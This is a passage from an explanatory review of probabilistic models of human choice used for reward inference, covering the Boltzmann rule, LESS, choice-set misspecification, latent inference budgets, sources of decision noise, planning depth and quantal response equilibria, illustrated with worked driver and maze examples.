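In the last experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm to show it how to carry a mug of coffee. One task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. An arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the observer must use a sample, and different samples contain different numbers of near-copies. Bobu and colleagues repeated each inference with ten different samples and measured how much the conclusions varied. In the laptop task, with one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent conclusions for samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories,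 but there was no significant difference for 300 or 1,000.

When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann rule. "LESS is More: Rethinking Probabilistic Models of Human Behavior" attributes this to a few demonstrations in sparse regions, which dominate the Boltzmann inference and lead it to much the same conclusion each time, right or wrong. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the paper can't determine whether LESS was also less accurate. It also acknowledges that the online task was very simple and that LESS relies on a list of features chosen in advance. If people distinguish paths by a feature missing from that list, LESS may group paths that they see as different.

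The attribute rule can also give odd results when choices come in sequence. Suppose our driver likes roads A and B equally and passes three junctions in a row. At each she can turn onto either road, and at the first two she can also carry on. The rule gives a probability of 0.5 that she ends up on A. If A is closed at the last junction, that probability rises to 0.54, because she is less inclined to put off taking A. Gul and colleagues note that there is little experimental evidence on how people behave in such sequences.

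### When a new option helps an old one

Suppose half of all drivers take a 20-minute road with a $5 toll, and the other half take a free 40-minute road. A third road then opens that also has a $5 toll but takes 25 minutes. Hardly anyone should want it, since the first toll road is faster for the same price. Yet marketing researchers have found that adding such a decoy can make the option it resembles more popular, which they call the attraction effect. In the related compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle. For example, a new 10-minute road with a $15 toll might draw people to the 20-minute road by making it look moderate.

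If rewards stay fixed, the Boltzmann rule can't predict that the first toll road's share will rise above one half. A new option adds a positive term to the denominator, so every existing option loses probability. Random utility models in general have the same limitation, because a driver who takes the first toll road after the decoy opens must like it better than the free road that day, and so would have taken it without the decoy. Gul and colleagues show that their attribute rule is a random utility model, so it can't produce these effects either.

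LESS isn't subject to this limit, but it predicts the opposite of the attraction effect, in which the option that resembles the decoy becomes more likely to be chosen. Suppose two roads have a reward of 3 each, and a decoy with a reward of 0 has a similarity of 0.5 to the second road, where 1 means identical. The decoy increases the second road's total similarity, which lowers its weight. The second road's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.39, while the first road's rises to 0.59.

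Gul and colleagues suggest allowing attributes with negative values. Suppose the first toll road has a unique attribute worth 4, the free road has one worth 3, and the toll is an attribute worth −1. The first toll road's probability is then (4 − 1) / (4 + 3 − 1) = 0.50. If a decoy with a unique attribute worth 0.6 is added, the two toll roads split the toll's penalty equally, and the first toll road's probability rises to (4 − 0.5) / 6.6 = 0.53. An observer who used the plain Boltzmann rule would have to conclude that the first toll road had become more rewarding relative to the free one.

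### When the observer has the wrong list

Even if every option is distinct, the observer may be wrong about which ones the agent considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she considered both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

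Our driver could be misread in the same way. Suppose her rewards for roads A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, but she has never noticed the turn for road A. With β = 1, she chooses between B and C and takes B on 88% of evenings. An observer who thinks she also considered A can explain this in two ways, and both are wrong:

- If he doesn't know whether she prefers A or B, he takes each evening on B as evidence for B. If he starts with equal odds, and the alternative is that the rewards of A and B are swapped, five evenings on B raise the probability that she prefers B to 0.993. With the correct choice set, the figure would be only 0.60.
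- If he knows her rewards, he must explain why she never takes the best road. The value of β that fits her choices best is about 0.06, so he concludes that she chooses almost at random.

People may miss options for many reasons, such as ending their search too soon. Freedman and colleagues ask which mismatches between a person's real choice set and the one a robot assumes do the most harm, whatever the cause. They simulated people who demonstrated paths across four grids containing patches of lava. Each person chose the best path in her own set. A robot then used the Boltzmann rule to infer how much she disliked lava and long journeys, once with her real choice set and once with a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot's plan loses because of the wrong set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

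| Assumed set compared with the real one | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves options out | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Adds options | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Adds options | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

The first two figures mirror each other because swapping the two sets swaps the robot's correct and mistaken conclusions. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if each pair of sets is equally likely in either order and the person would make the same choice from both sets. Individual mistakes of these kinds can still help or hurt, and there is no reason to expect a real designer to leave options out as often as she adds them.

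The last row has by far the largest mean regret, but the figure is imprecise because it comes from 24 simulated cases, and one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half the mean. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch.

It is clearer why the occasional disaster happens than how bad it is. If the robot's assumed set of options leaves out the worse ones the person rejected and includes better ones she never considered, her choice may be the worst in that set. The robot then infers the opposite of what she wants.

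Suppose our driver is new in town and knows only road C, which takes 50 minutes, and road D, which takes 60. She takes C. The observer wants to know whether each minute lowers her reward by 0.1 or raises it by 0.1. If he correctly assumes she chose between C and D, her choice favors the view that she dislikes long drives by 2.7 to 1. If he wrongly assumes she also knew roads A and B, which take 20 and 30 minutes, her choice favors the view that she enjoys them by 7.4 to 1. If he also leaves out D, the ratio rises to 24 to 1.

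Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large assumed set, because the robot is then less likely to leave out options a person rejected. The driver's case and one of their own experiments show that this limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. In the experiment, which used a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot's set also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because she didn't take that path, the robot badly misjudged her preferences, with a regret of 0.666.

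A larger set is also likely to contain more near-copies, so a designer who follows this advice with the plain Boltzmann rule may reduce one error while increasing another. The robot can detect some mistakes, because a choice outside its set shows that the set is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe default. They also propose that robots check suspicious cases with the person, but had not yet tested this. Their choice sets were mostly random, so the results don't show how often each kind of mismatch occurs in practice.

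## When does the rule mistake limited reasoning for a different goal?

An agent can miss an option by accident, like the driver who never noticed the turn for road A, or because finding it takes more thought than she gives the problem. In the second case, she misses the same kind of option whenever the problem is hard, and an observer who repeatedly sees her pass it up may conclude that she doesn't want it.

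The Boltzmann rule predicts choices from each option's true reward, so it can't represent how hard that reward is to find out. Rational inattention doesn't solve this problem, because it penalises the agent for acquiring information, not for steps of search.

### Two stars in a maze

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze. She goes to a blue star when it is the only one there, but heads for an orange star when the maze contains both. In a third maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but is harder to find, and she goes to the blue star instead. No set of rewards could explain all three journeys if she always chose optimally, but an agent who prefers orange and can look only a limited way ahead would make all three.

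Suppose the star she prefers has a reward of 2, the other has a reward of 1, and β is 2. The observer initially thinks both preferences are equally likely, and he watches her only in hard mazes. Under the Boltzmann rule, she takes her preferred star with probability 0.88. One blue choice raises his probability that she prefers blue from 0.5 to 0.88, and three raise it to 0.998.

Suppose that in mazes like these she fails to find the orange star 90% of the time, and takes the blue one whenever that happens. If she prefers orange, she takes blue with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.91. If she prefers blue, she takes it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.99. She is very likely to take the blue star either way, so the observer learns very little from seeing her do it. A model that includes the 90% failure rate puts the probability that she prefers blue at 0.52 after one blue choice and 0.56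 after three. Even ten blue choices would raise it only to 0.69.

### When the observer sees noise instead

Sometimes the observer ends up undecided instead of inferring the wrong goal. Suppose he watches her in five easy mazes, where she always finds both stars, and five hard ones. She takes orange in every easy maze and blue in every hard one. With β fixed at 2, the two halves of the evidence cancel exactly, and he still thinks the two preferences are equally likely.

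If he estimates β from the same data, the best fit is 0, so he concludes that she chooses at random. If she did, the probability of her ten choices would be one in 1,024. If she instead prefers orange but misses it in 90% of hard mazes, the probability of those choices is about one in three. Her behaviour was quite regular, but the Boltzmann rule could fit it only as random choice.

Which mistake the observer makes depends on the mixture of mazes. With two easy mazes and eight hard ones, and the same pattern of choices, the best-fitting β is 1.39, which gives a probability of 0.9998 that she prefers blue. The observer's conclusion about her tastes has changed because there are more hard mazes. The model that includes her misses gives a probability of 0.97 that she prefers orange.

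Estimating a separate β for easy and hard mazes does not fully solve the problem. In the five-and-five case, two explanations fit equally well. She may prefer orange and choose carefully in easy mazes but at random in hard ones, or she may prefer blue and choose carefully in hard mazes but at random in easy ones. The observer can favor the first explanation by assuming that people choose better when the problem is easier. But that explanation predicts that she takes the blue star in half of the hard mazes, and she actually takes it in 91% of them. The model cannot match this figure because no nonnegative β can make her more likely to take the star she likes less.

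### Are people noisier in harder problems?

The assumption that people choose better in easier problems has good support. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices from people playing 2,416 games. In each game, a player picked one of two strategies, and the payoff also depended on what an unseen opponent picked. Players received no feedback between games, so they had little chance to learn.

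Zhu and colleagues scored models of these choices on a scale where 0% means random guessing and 100% means predicting as well as a neural network trained directly on the data. A model that assumed perfectly rational play on both sides scored 24%. A model with the Boltzmann rule, risk aversion and some reasoning about the opponent scored 82%, with the same β in every game. They then let a second network set both the player's β and the β that players expect of their opponents for each game. This raised the score to 96%, and the player's own β accounted for more of the gain than the expected β. The models had to predict choices in games left out of their training, so extra flexibility alone can't explain the improvement.

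To check whether a low β reflects difficulty, Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from features of the games, such as how many steps of reasoning a player needs to reach the rational solution. People took longer on games that scored higher on the index. In a second experiment with 500 new games, they also felt less certain that they had chosen well. The correlations were all in the expected direction but weak, between 0.21 and 0.24.

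A fixed β therefore doesn't capture how people choose more erratically as problems get harder. Letting β fall with difficulty fixes this, but it still can't represent an agent who reliably takes the blue star because she never finds the orange one. To predict her choice, the observer has to model what her search would have found.

### The latent inference budget model

Jacob and colleagues propose to do this with a "latent inference budget model". An inference budget is the amount of computation an agent does before she acts, and it is latent because the observer can't see it. The model relies on anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. For example, someone in a maze might look one step further ahead with each round of thought. She can stop after any round and take the best move she has found so far.

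The model works as follows:

1. The observer chooses an anytime algorithm that might describe how the agent reasons.
2. At each decision, the agent draws a budget n from a distribution of her own. A careful agent draws large budgets more often.
3. She runs the algorithm for n steps, which gives her an estimated value for each action, and chooses according to those estimates.
4. The observer doesn't know n, so he averages over all the budgets she might have had.
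5. He then looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that together make her observed choices most probable.

The fourth step gives the probability of an action a:

P(a) = Σ p(n) P(a | r, n)

The sum runs over the possible budgets, p(n) is the probability of budget n, and P(a | r, n) is the probability that she picks a if her rewards are r and she searches for n steps. For most algorithms this sum would take far too long to compute, because the observer would have to rerun the agent's reasoning for every possible budget. With an anytime algorithm he needs only one run, because a search of 100 steps passes through every shorter search, and he can record all 100 predictions as it goes.

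Suppose the agent checks positions in the maze one at a time. In both mazes she finds the blue star after checking 5 positions. She finds the orange star after 5 positions in the easy maze and 50 in the hard one, which is full of dead ends. A star she hasn't found counts as 0, orange is worth 2, blue is worth 1, and β is 2:

| | Chance of taking blue, easy maze | Chance of taking blue, hard maze |
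|---|---|---|
| Budget of 20 positions | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Budget of 100 positions | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Each budget half the time | 0.12 | 0.50 |

With a budget of 20, she finds only the blue star in the hard maze, so she compares 1 with 0 and usually takes the blue star. An observer who sees her in mazes with different numbers of dead ends can find the number at which she switches from orange to blue, which shows how far she searches. This calculation still uses the Boltzmann rule and only replaces the true values in the exponent with the ones she has found.

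Jacob and colleagues point out that an observer who knows an agent's reasoning budget could also help the agent. In their third maze, the observer could tell the agent to start by going right, which is useful only if the agent wants the orange star and can't work out how to reach it.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. In each, they compared how often it and a rival made the right prediction:

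| Task | Whose choices | Budget model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, grouped by skill | People | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, grouped by difficulty | People | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | People | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | People | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| Chess, grouped by time limit | People | 44.15% | 43.61% |

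The mazes had five exits with different rewards. Five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, used the exits' distances and rewards to estimate the value of the places they could reach, and moved accordingly. The budget model recovered the five search depths almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model, fitted to the same agents, gave values of β that didn't differ significantly between the agents that searched 1 and 20 steps ahead, so in this task β didn't measure how much an agent had reasoned.

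This is by far the largest gain of the three, but the simulated agents followed the budget model exactly, down to the formula for guessing values. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and present the test as a check under ideal conditions. The Boltzmann model also looks like a weak comparison, because it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing blindly among the four directions. As printed, its formula values a move by the best exit reachable afterwards, however far away. If an agent can turn back, the same best exit is reachable after any move, so the formula gives every move the same value.

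The maze test also leaves open whether the method finds the right rewards. Jacob and colleagues report how well it recovered the budgets but not how well it recovered the values of the exits. Because the agents chose partly at random, nobody could have predicted every move, so the paper's suggestion that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from mistakes about the rewards can't be quite right. If it is mostly right, though, the method inferred the agents' reasoning limits more accurately than their goals.

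In the second task, a speaker saw three color patches and had to describe one so that a listener could pick it out. The models had to infer which patch the speaker meant. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker and listener do about each other. Suppose a listener who takes words literally picks the target 50% of the time on hearing "purple", which fits two of the patches, and 80% of the time on hearing "blue". A speaker who thinks one round ahead chooses words in proportion to those figures, so she says "blue" 62% of the time, even though the patch on its own might look purple. The competing Boltzmann model always uses one round, and its β sets how strongly the speaker favors the more helpful word.

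Neither model was clearly better. When players were grouped by skill, the budget model led by 0.1 percentage points, or about five of the roughly 4,700 test rounds. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, it trailed by about 38 rounds and also did worse than a model with no reasoning about the other player, which scored 83.3%. The speaker's words usually made the target clear, so a theory of her reasoning could add little.

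The fitted budgets made more sense than the fitted values of β. The weakest players were fitted as entirely literal speakers, and the stronger ones as a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who thought about the listener. Thinking about the listener appeared only in the hardest rounds. Two models can therefore make almost the same predictions but imply very different explanations of people's behavior.

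For chess, Jacob and colleagues used a search that builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, with the number of positions as the budget. The budget model had a small advantage over its rival in all three groupings. With players grouped by rating, the advantage was 48 of the 12,040 moves in the test set. Fitted budgets rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time available, as expected.

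The chess result, however, is not evidence for or against the Boltzmann rule. The rival model's parameter was a constant inside the search that controls how closely it follows a network's predictions of human moves. The players' goal was also known, because everyone was trying to win. Jacob and colleagues learned the values of positions from about six million moves before fitting the budgets, so they never had to separate what the players wanted from how far ahead they looked.

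Only the colour game tested the model on people whose goals the observer had to infer, and its results were mixed. There is good evidence that a hidden budget can be measured, but much weaker evidence that measuring it improves inferences about what people want.

### Inferring goals from bad plans

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the second point more directly with an earlier model. This model also gives the agent a random search budget, which averages 38 positions in the simulations. When the budget runs out, she sets off towards a promising place she has found, and she plans again when she gets there or when something unexpected happens. The Boltzmann formula here governs which positions she is likely to explore while planning, and she carries out the resulting plan without further noise.

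One of their puzzles has three gems behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. An agent who wants the blue gem uses her only key on the first door in the gem's direction, without noticing that she needs two keys. She gets stuck, but anyone watching can still tell which gem she wanted. Eight people judged the agent's goal at various points in ten such journeys, six of which involved detours or failures. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the budget model and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model. When an agent went back for a key she had passed, the Boltzmann model was slow to change its estimate, because it treats undoing a move as a fairly likely slip.

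The results are less one-sided when the models are judged on accuracy rather than agreement with the eight people. The fairest Boltzmann comparison had an advantage no real observer would have, because it was given in advance the positions to calculate values for. In the gem puzzle, a quarter of the way through each journey, the budget model ranked the true goal first 74% of the time and this Boltzmann model 44%. Three quarters of the way through, the figures were 74% and 80%. The Boltzmann model was ahead at that stage in all four kinds of puzzle, even though many of the journeys came from agents built on the budget model.

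So an observer who uses the Boltzmann rule can still infer the right goal when the agent's planning is limited. These puzzles had between three and 20 possible goals, and by the end of a journey the agent had often come close to one of them. In three of the four puzzles, the Boltzmann model also assigned the true goal a much lower probability than the budget model did, as we would expect if it treated the agent's detours as noise.

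*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where more data makes standard Boltzmann inference less accurate. A taxi driver knows the way to her workplace, which is a block from one of the town's landmarks. To reach the landmark, she drives to work first and then goes the last block, which saves her from planning a new route but isn't always the quickest way. An observer uses her trips to infer which streets, if any, are free of the usual penalty for driving, perhaps because they have little traffic or because she likes them. As the observer sees more trips, standard Boltzmann inference assigns less and less probability to the true answer, while a model that includes her planning shortcuts continues to assign it a high probability.

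The second model has an advantage because it includes the shortcuts that the simulated driver actually uses to plan. When the observer knew only a range of possible shortcuts, it assigned the true rewards a probability of 0.55 after five trips, compared with less than 0.03 for standard inference.

The same paper also tests the idea on people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The observer sees the first few clicks and has to say which of two equally distant articles the player is heading for. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Standard Boltzmann inference was right 62% of the time on average, and adding familiar routes to popular pages such as "United States" raised this to 66%. That is a worthwhile gain, and unlike the chess result, it concerns goals the observer didn't know.

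Later models combine several kinds of limit. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that can also confuse their goal with a similar one or slip when carrying out a plan. The simulated agents in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) search up to a fixed limit, then apply the Boltzmann rule to the costs they have estimated.

### Later attempts to measure the limit

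Impatience can look like limited reasoning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) models experts who have the same rewards but plan different distances ahead, giving each a separate, unknown discount factor. A low discount factor can explain why someone gives up on a distant star, but not why they give up on one that is no farther away than before but harder to find. In Jacob and colleagues' second and third mazes, the star is equally near but not equally hard to find, so a discount factor would predict the same choice in both.

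Jarrett and colleagues measure limits on how flexibly an agent acts, how optimistic her beliefs are and how well she tolerates surprises. They model these limits as penalties on information, so they too leave out the number of steps in a search.

The amount of reasoning people do can also vary predictably from one decision to the next. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess program that searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think for longer. The aim was an even match for players of any strength. The program missed this aim by 49 points on average, and by 95 at worst, on chess's standard Elo rating scale. A version with the same total computation but without this adjustment matched players less closely. This is evidence that people put more effort into harder positions, though the program only predicts their play and doesn't infer their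 goals.

Besides limits on search, an observer might estimate limits on memory, which *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses to explain apparently irrational behaviour. Its method keeps many guesses about how an agent's memory works and what she currently remembers, and gives more weight to those that predict her actions well. It assumes that both she and the observer know how their environment works, so it doesn't cover the driver who wrongly believes that a road is shut.

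Language models offer an unusual chance to check such inferences, because many write out their reasoning before they act. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and used another language model to turn each into a tree of the moves it mentioned. On average the models looked 1 to 3.5 moves ahead. Earlier research had inferred that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, although *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) found that a one-move search described people facing unfamiliar games slightly better than a three-move search did.

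Chen and colleagues then asked how much of this search affected the choice. They compared two ways of scoring a candidate move, using both scores in the Boltzmann formula. The first worked back from the furthest positions in the tree, and the second used only the position right after the move. The second predicted play better for every language model they fitted. In turns where only one score was right, it was the second 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

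An experiment on three of the models supported the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues deleted the concluding paragraphs and everything about the chosen move, the models picked a different move in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. An observer who set these models' budgets by the depth of their written plans would therefore set them too high, and might mistake a blunder for a deliberate choice.

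The short-sighted score partly accounts for the future, because it counts threats such as three pieces in a row, which matter only for later moves. The results also come from a single game, and mostly from models such as DeepSeek-R1 that newer systems have overtaken. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep analysis may be sensible for a model whose predictions become unreliable several moves ahead. In that case, its effective budget would depend on how reliable its predictions are as well as on how long it reasons.

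## Is human inconsistency noise in choosing or noise in reasoning?

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently the second time. The Boltzmann rule describes this inconsistency with a single number, β, which does not show where the randomness comes from. Our driver may misread a road sign, add up the delays wrongly, or work out the best road and then miss the turn.

A fitted β combines all three. Suppose each adds independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to how much better road A looks than road B. The variances add, so the total noise has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, and the Boltzmann rule fits her choices with a β of about 1.05. If a navigation system stopped her from ever missing a turn, β would rise only to 1.28. An observer who took β as a measure of how carefully she drives would have expected a much bigger increase.

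An experimenter can separate noise in choosing from noise in reasoning by changing how much reasoning a choice requires. Noise in reasoning enters at every step, so it builds up as the reasoning gets longer, whereas noise in choosing enters only once, at the end.

### Cards from two decks

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment built on this difference. Participants saw a sequence of 2 to 16 "cards", about three a second, each showing a tilted striped pattern. All the cards in a sequence came from the same deck, which was either pink or blue. Patterns from the pink deck tended to lean one way and patterns from the blue deck the other, but their angles overlapped so much that no single card was enough to identify the deck. After the last card, participants pressed a button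 to say which deck the cards came from, and then saw the correct answer.

The best method is to score each card by how strongly it favors pink over blue, add up the scores, and answer pink if the total is positive. If the pink deck centers on a tilt of 45° and the blue deck on −45°, a card with tilt θ scores sin(2θ). A card at 45° scores 1, which multiplies the odds of pink by 2.7, and an upright card scores 0.

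Participants could make mistakes by misjudging a tilt (sensory noise), by scoring the tilts or adding up the scores incorrectly (inference noise), or by pressing the wrong button despite a correct total (selection noise). Drugowitsch and colleagues modelled selection noise with the Boltzmann rule, using the evidence for each deck in place of its reward.

Suppose each card adds inference noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 4 cards the total noise has a standard deviation of 1, and fitting the Boltzmann rule gives a β of about 1.8. After 16 cards the standard deviation is 2 and β falls to 0.9. If all the noise came from the final choice, β would be the same after 4 cards as after 16.

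The variance of the participants' noise grew almost linearly with the number of cards, which selection noise alone couldn't explain. Sensory noise also grows with the number of cards, so a second experiment measured it separately. In half of the trials, a tone signaled that participants should classify only the last card, which required no adding up. They could reliably tell apart tilts that differed by about 2.4°. Sensory noise could explain all their mistakes with whole sequences only if this threshold were 21°.

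When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three sources together, inference noise dominated:

| | Sensory | Inference | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance, experiment 1 | 5.8% | 88.7% | 5.5% |
| Share of the variance, experiment 2 | 1.1% | 96.1% | 3.2% |
| Non-optimal choices from this source alone, experiment 1 | 2% | 13% | 3% |
| Non-optimal choices from this source alone, experiment 2 | 2% | 16% | 3% |

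The last two rows come from simulations with only one source of noise active. Selection noise looks more important in these rows than in the first two because the number of mistakes depends roughly on the standard deviation of the noise rather than its variance. Even so, inference noise on its own would cause four or five times as many mistakes as selection noise on its own.

### Imprecise or just wrong?

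These figures don't yet show that the reasoning was random. Somebody who always gives too much weight to the last card will often disagree with the ideal answer, but she will make the same mistake whenever she sees the same cards. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that much of the variability researchers attribute to noise in the brain comes from faulty inference of this kind.

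The third experiment tested this by secretly showing every sequence twice, at different times. A fixed bias leads to the same answer both times, while random errors lead to different ones. Participants' fixed biases, which included giving too much weight to recent cards and to patterns close to vertical or horizontal, accounted for 33% of the variance with two decks and 37% with three. The rest of the variance was not consistent. A slowly drifting strategy could also have produced different answers to the same cards, but Drugowitsch and colleagues looked for such drift and found none.

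A later experiment, reported in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating* (Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart), supports the main result. In a related task, 29 people were right 77% of the time, compared with 87% for a reasoner who saw the patterns no more clearly than they did but combined the evidence perfectly. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) adds that people may not know how imprecise they are. On this account, people who judge the average tilt of several patterns allow for the noise in what they see but not for the noise that their averaging adds.

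The card experiments are evidence against one interpretation of the Boltzmann rule, in which people know how good each option is and then choose with some randomness. They are much more compatible with the random utility interpretation, in which how good each option seems varies a little from one choice to the next. A softmax curve could still fit the choices well for sequences of any one length. But its β would have to fall as the sequences got longer, so an observer who estimated β from short sequences would overestimate it for long ones. People still got more answers right with more cards, because the evidence grew faster than the noise.

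The task was also narrow. Every participant wanted to name the right deck, and the cards went by too fast for anyone to check their sums. The 5% share for selection noise may not hold for a driver who has plenty of time to plan her route but then has to find a badly marked turn in the dark.

### Errors that last

People often learn how good the options are by trying them, and a mistake in learning can last much longer than a slip in choosing. Suppose our driver estimates the rewards of roads A and B at 2.5 and 2.3, when they are actually 3 and 2. She takes A, gets 3, and should raise her estimate by 40% of the difference, to 2.7. Instead she misremembers the drive and lowers it to 2.0. Road B now looks better, so she takes it the next evening. Her estimate for B falls towards 2 but never below it, so without further noise she keeps taking B and never corrects her estimate for A. If she had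 only missed the turn for A, she would have taken the worse road for one evening.

Noise in learning therefore breaks the assumption that errors are independent over time, which lets experimenters distinguish it from noise in choosing. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) fits one parameter for random errors in updating and a temperature for the final choice. When rewards were more volatile, people chose more variably but learned more precisely. A single β can't represent this because it would mix two opposite changes.

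Even the inconsistency that remains in the final choice need not be error. A driver may take road B to find out whether the roadworks there have finished. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning changes as people grow up, notes that researchers have traditionally used the fitted β to measure such exploration, but that it could equally reflect noise in the decision, and that the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. An observer could look for a sign of deliberate exploration, such as a preference for the road the driver has tried less often, but random exploration leaves no such sign.

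### How far ahead people plan

Reasoning can fail in more ways when it involves planning a sequence of moves. Chen and colleagues tested language models on the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used to study people in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*.

Their model of a player works in four stages:

1. It gives each position a quick value by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and weighting them.
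2. Before each move, it drops some of these features at random, as if the player had overlooked them.
3. It builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and discarding branches that look bad. Each value also carries some random noise.
4. It stops at a random point and plays the move that looks best.

In van Opheusden and colleagues' model, the randomness is in what the player notices, how she values positions and how long she searches. Fitted to 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of moves that weren't used to fit it. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and concluded that it needed both the tree search and the tendency to overlook features to predict people's moves.

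Overlooked features produce a pattern of mistakes that the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β can't reproduce. Suppose a player fails to notice one in ten of her opponent's threats to win. She then leaves about one in ten unblocked, whether the game is for fun or for $1,000. Under the Boltzmann rule, the same mistake becomes exponentially rarer as the stakes rise. At β = 1, in a choice between two moves, an error that loses 3 units of reward happens about once in 21 choices, and one that loses 10 units happens about once in 22,000.

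Van Opheusden and colleagues then asked how practice changes play. Thirty people played five sessions against a computer and gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer overlooked features for 46, while the quality of the players' feature weights didn't improve. Planning depth, the length of the line of play that the model rates best for both sides, also rose among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. So did the quality of their weights, which had started lower.

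A test with time limits gave a less clear result. When players had 20 seconds for a move instead of 5, they planned further ahead according to the fitted model, as they should if depth measures computation, but they didn't play any better. In the model, this is because they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit. That may be right, but both changes are inferred from the model, and the evidence for them is weaker than if the players had improved.

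The usual estimate of four to six moves also needs careful interpretation, because noise builds up along each line of play. The model's plans are therefore less reliable for later moves than for the first few, and it often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. A person's planning depth also varies with the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people collected gems in puzzles that required plans of one to eight steps. In each group of puzzles, the simulated planner that best matched their first attempts looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required. Watching someone solve only two-step puzzles would therefore not show how far ahead they could plan.

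The model of the board game still fails to predict most moves, so noise in the players' final choices can't be ruled out. Some of those failures may come from randomness in the players and others from features missing from the model. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains neural networks on a very large record of games to estimate how well any model could predict the moves. The error that remains in the best network's predictions is an upper limit on the noise, but it doesn't show whether that noise arose in the reasoning or in the choice.

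### When the other player is noisy too

In a game against another person, the reward of each option depends on what the other player does. Suppose a driver wants to speed home on road A or road B, and a police officer can watch only one of them. If the officer is on the other road, speeding is worth 4 to her on A and 1 on B. If he is on the same road, she gets 0. He gets 1 for catching her and 0 otherwise.

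In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Here both players must randomise. The officer watches road A 80% of the time, because only that rate makes both roads equally good for the driver (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). The driver takes A half the time, because only that rate makes both roads equally good for the officer. Oddly, the 4 affects how often the officer watches A but not how often the driver takes it.

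McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the perfect players with noisy ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses randomly but favors options with higher expected reward, and correctly anticipates how noisy the other is. In the most common version, each follows the Boltzmann rule. Let p be the probability that the driver takes A and q the probability that the officer watches it. Road A gives her 4(1 − q) on average and road B gives her q, a difference of 4 − 5q. For the officer, watching A is better than watching B by p − (1 − p). The equilibrium is the pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations:

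p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4 − 5q)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1)))

To solve them at β = 1, we start with an officer who picks a road at random. The driver then takes A with probability 0.818. An officer who expects this watches A with probability 0.654, and a driver who expects that officer takes A with probability 0.675. If we keep repeating these steps, the probabilities converge to p = 0.722 and q = 0.609.

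| | Driver takes A | Officer watches A |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| β = 1 | 0.722 | 0.609 |
| β = 3 | 0.682 | 0.749 |
| β = 10 | 0.568 | 0.795 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.800 |

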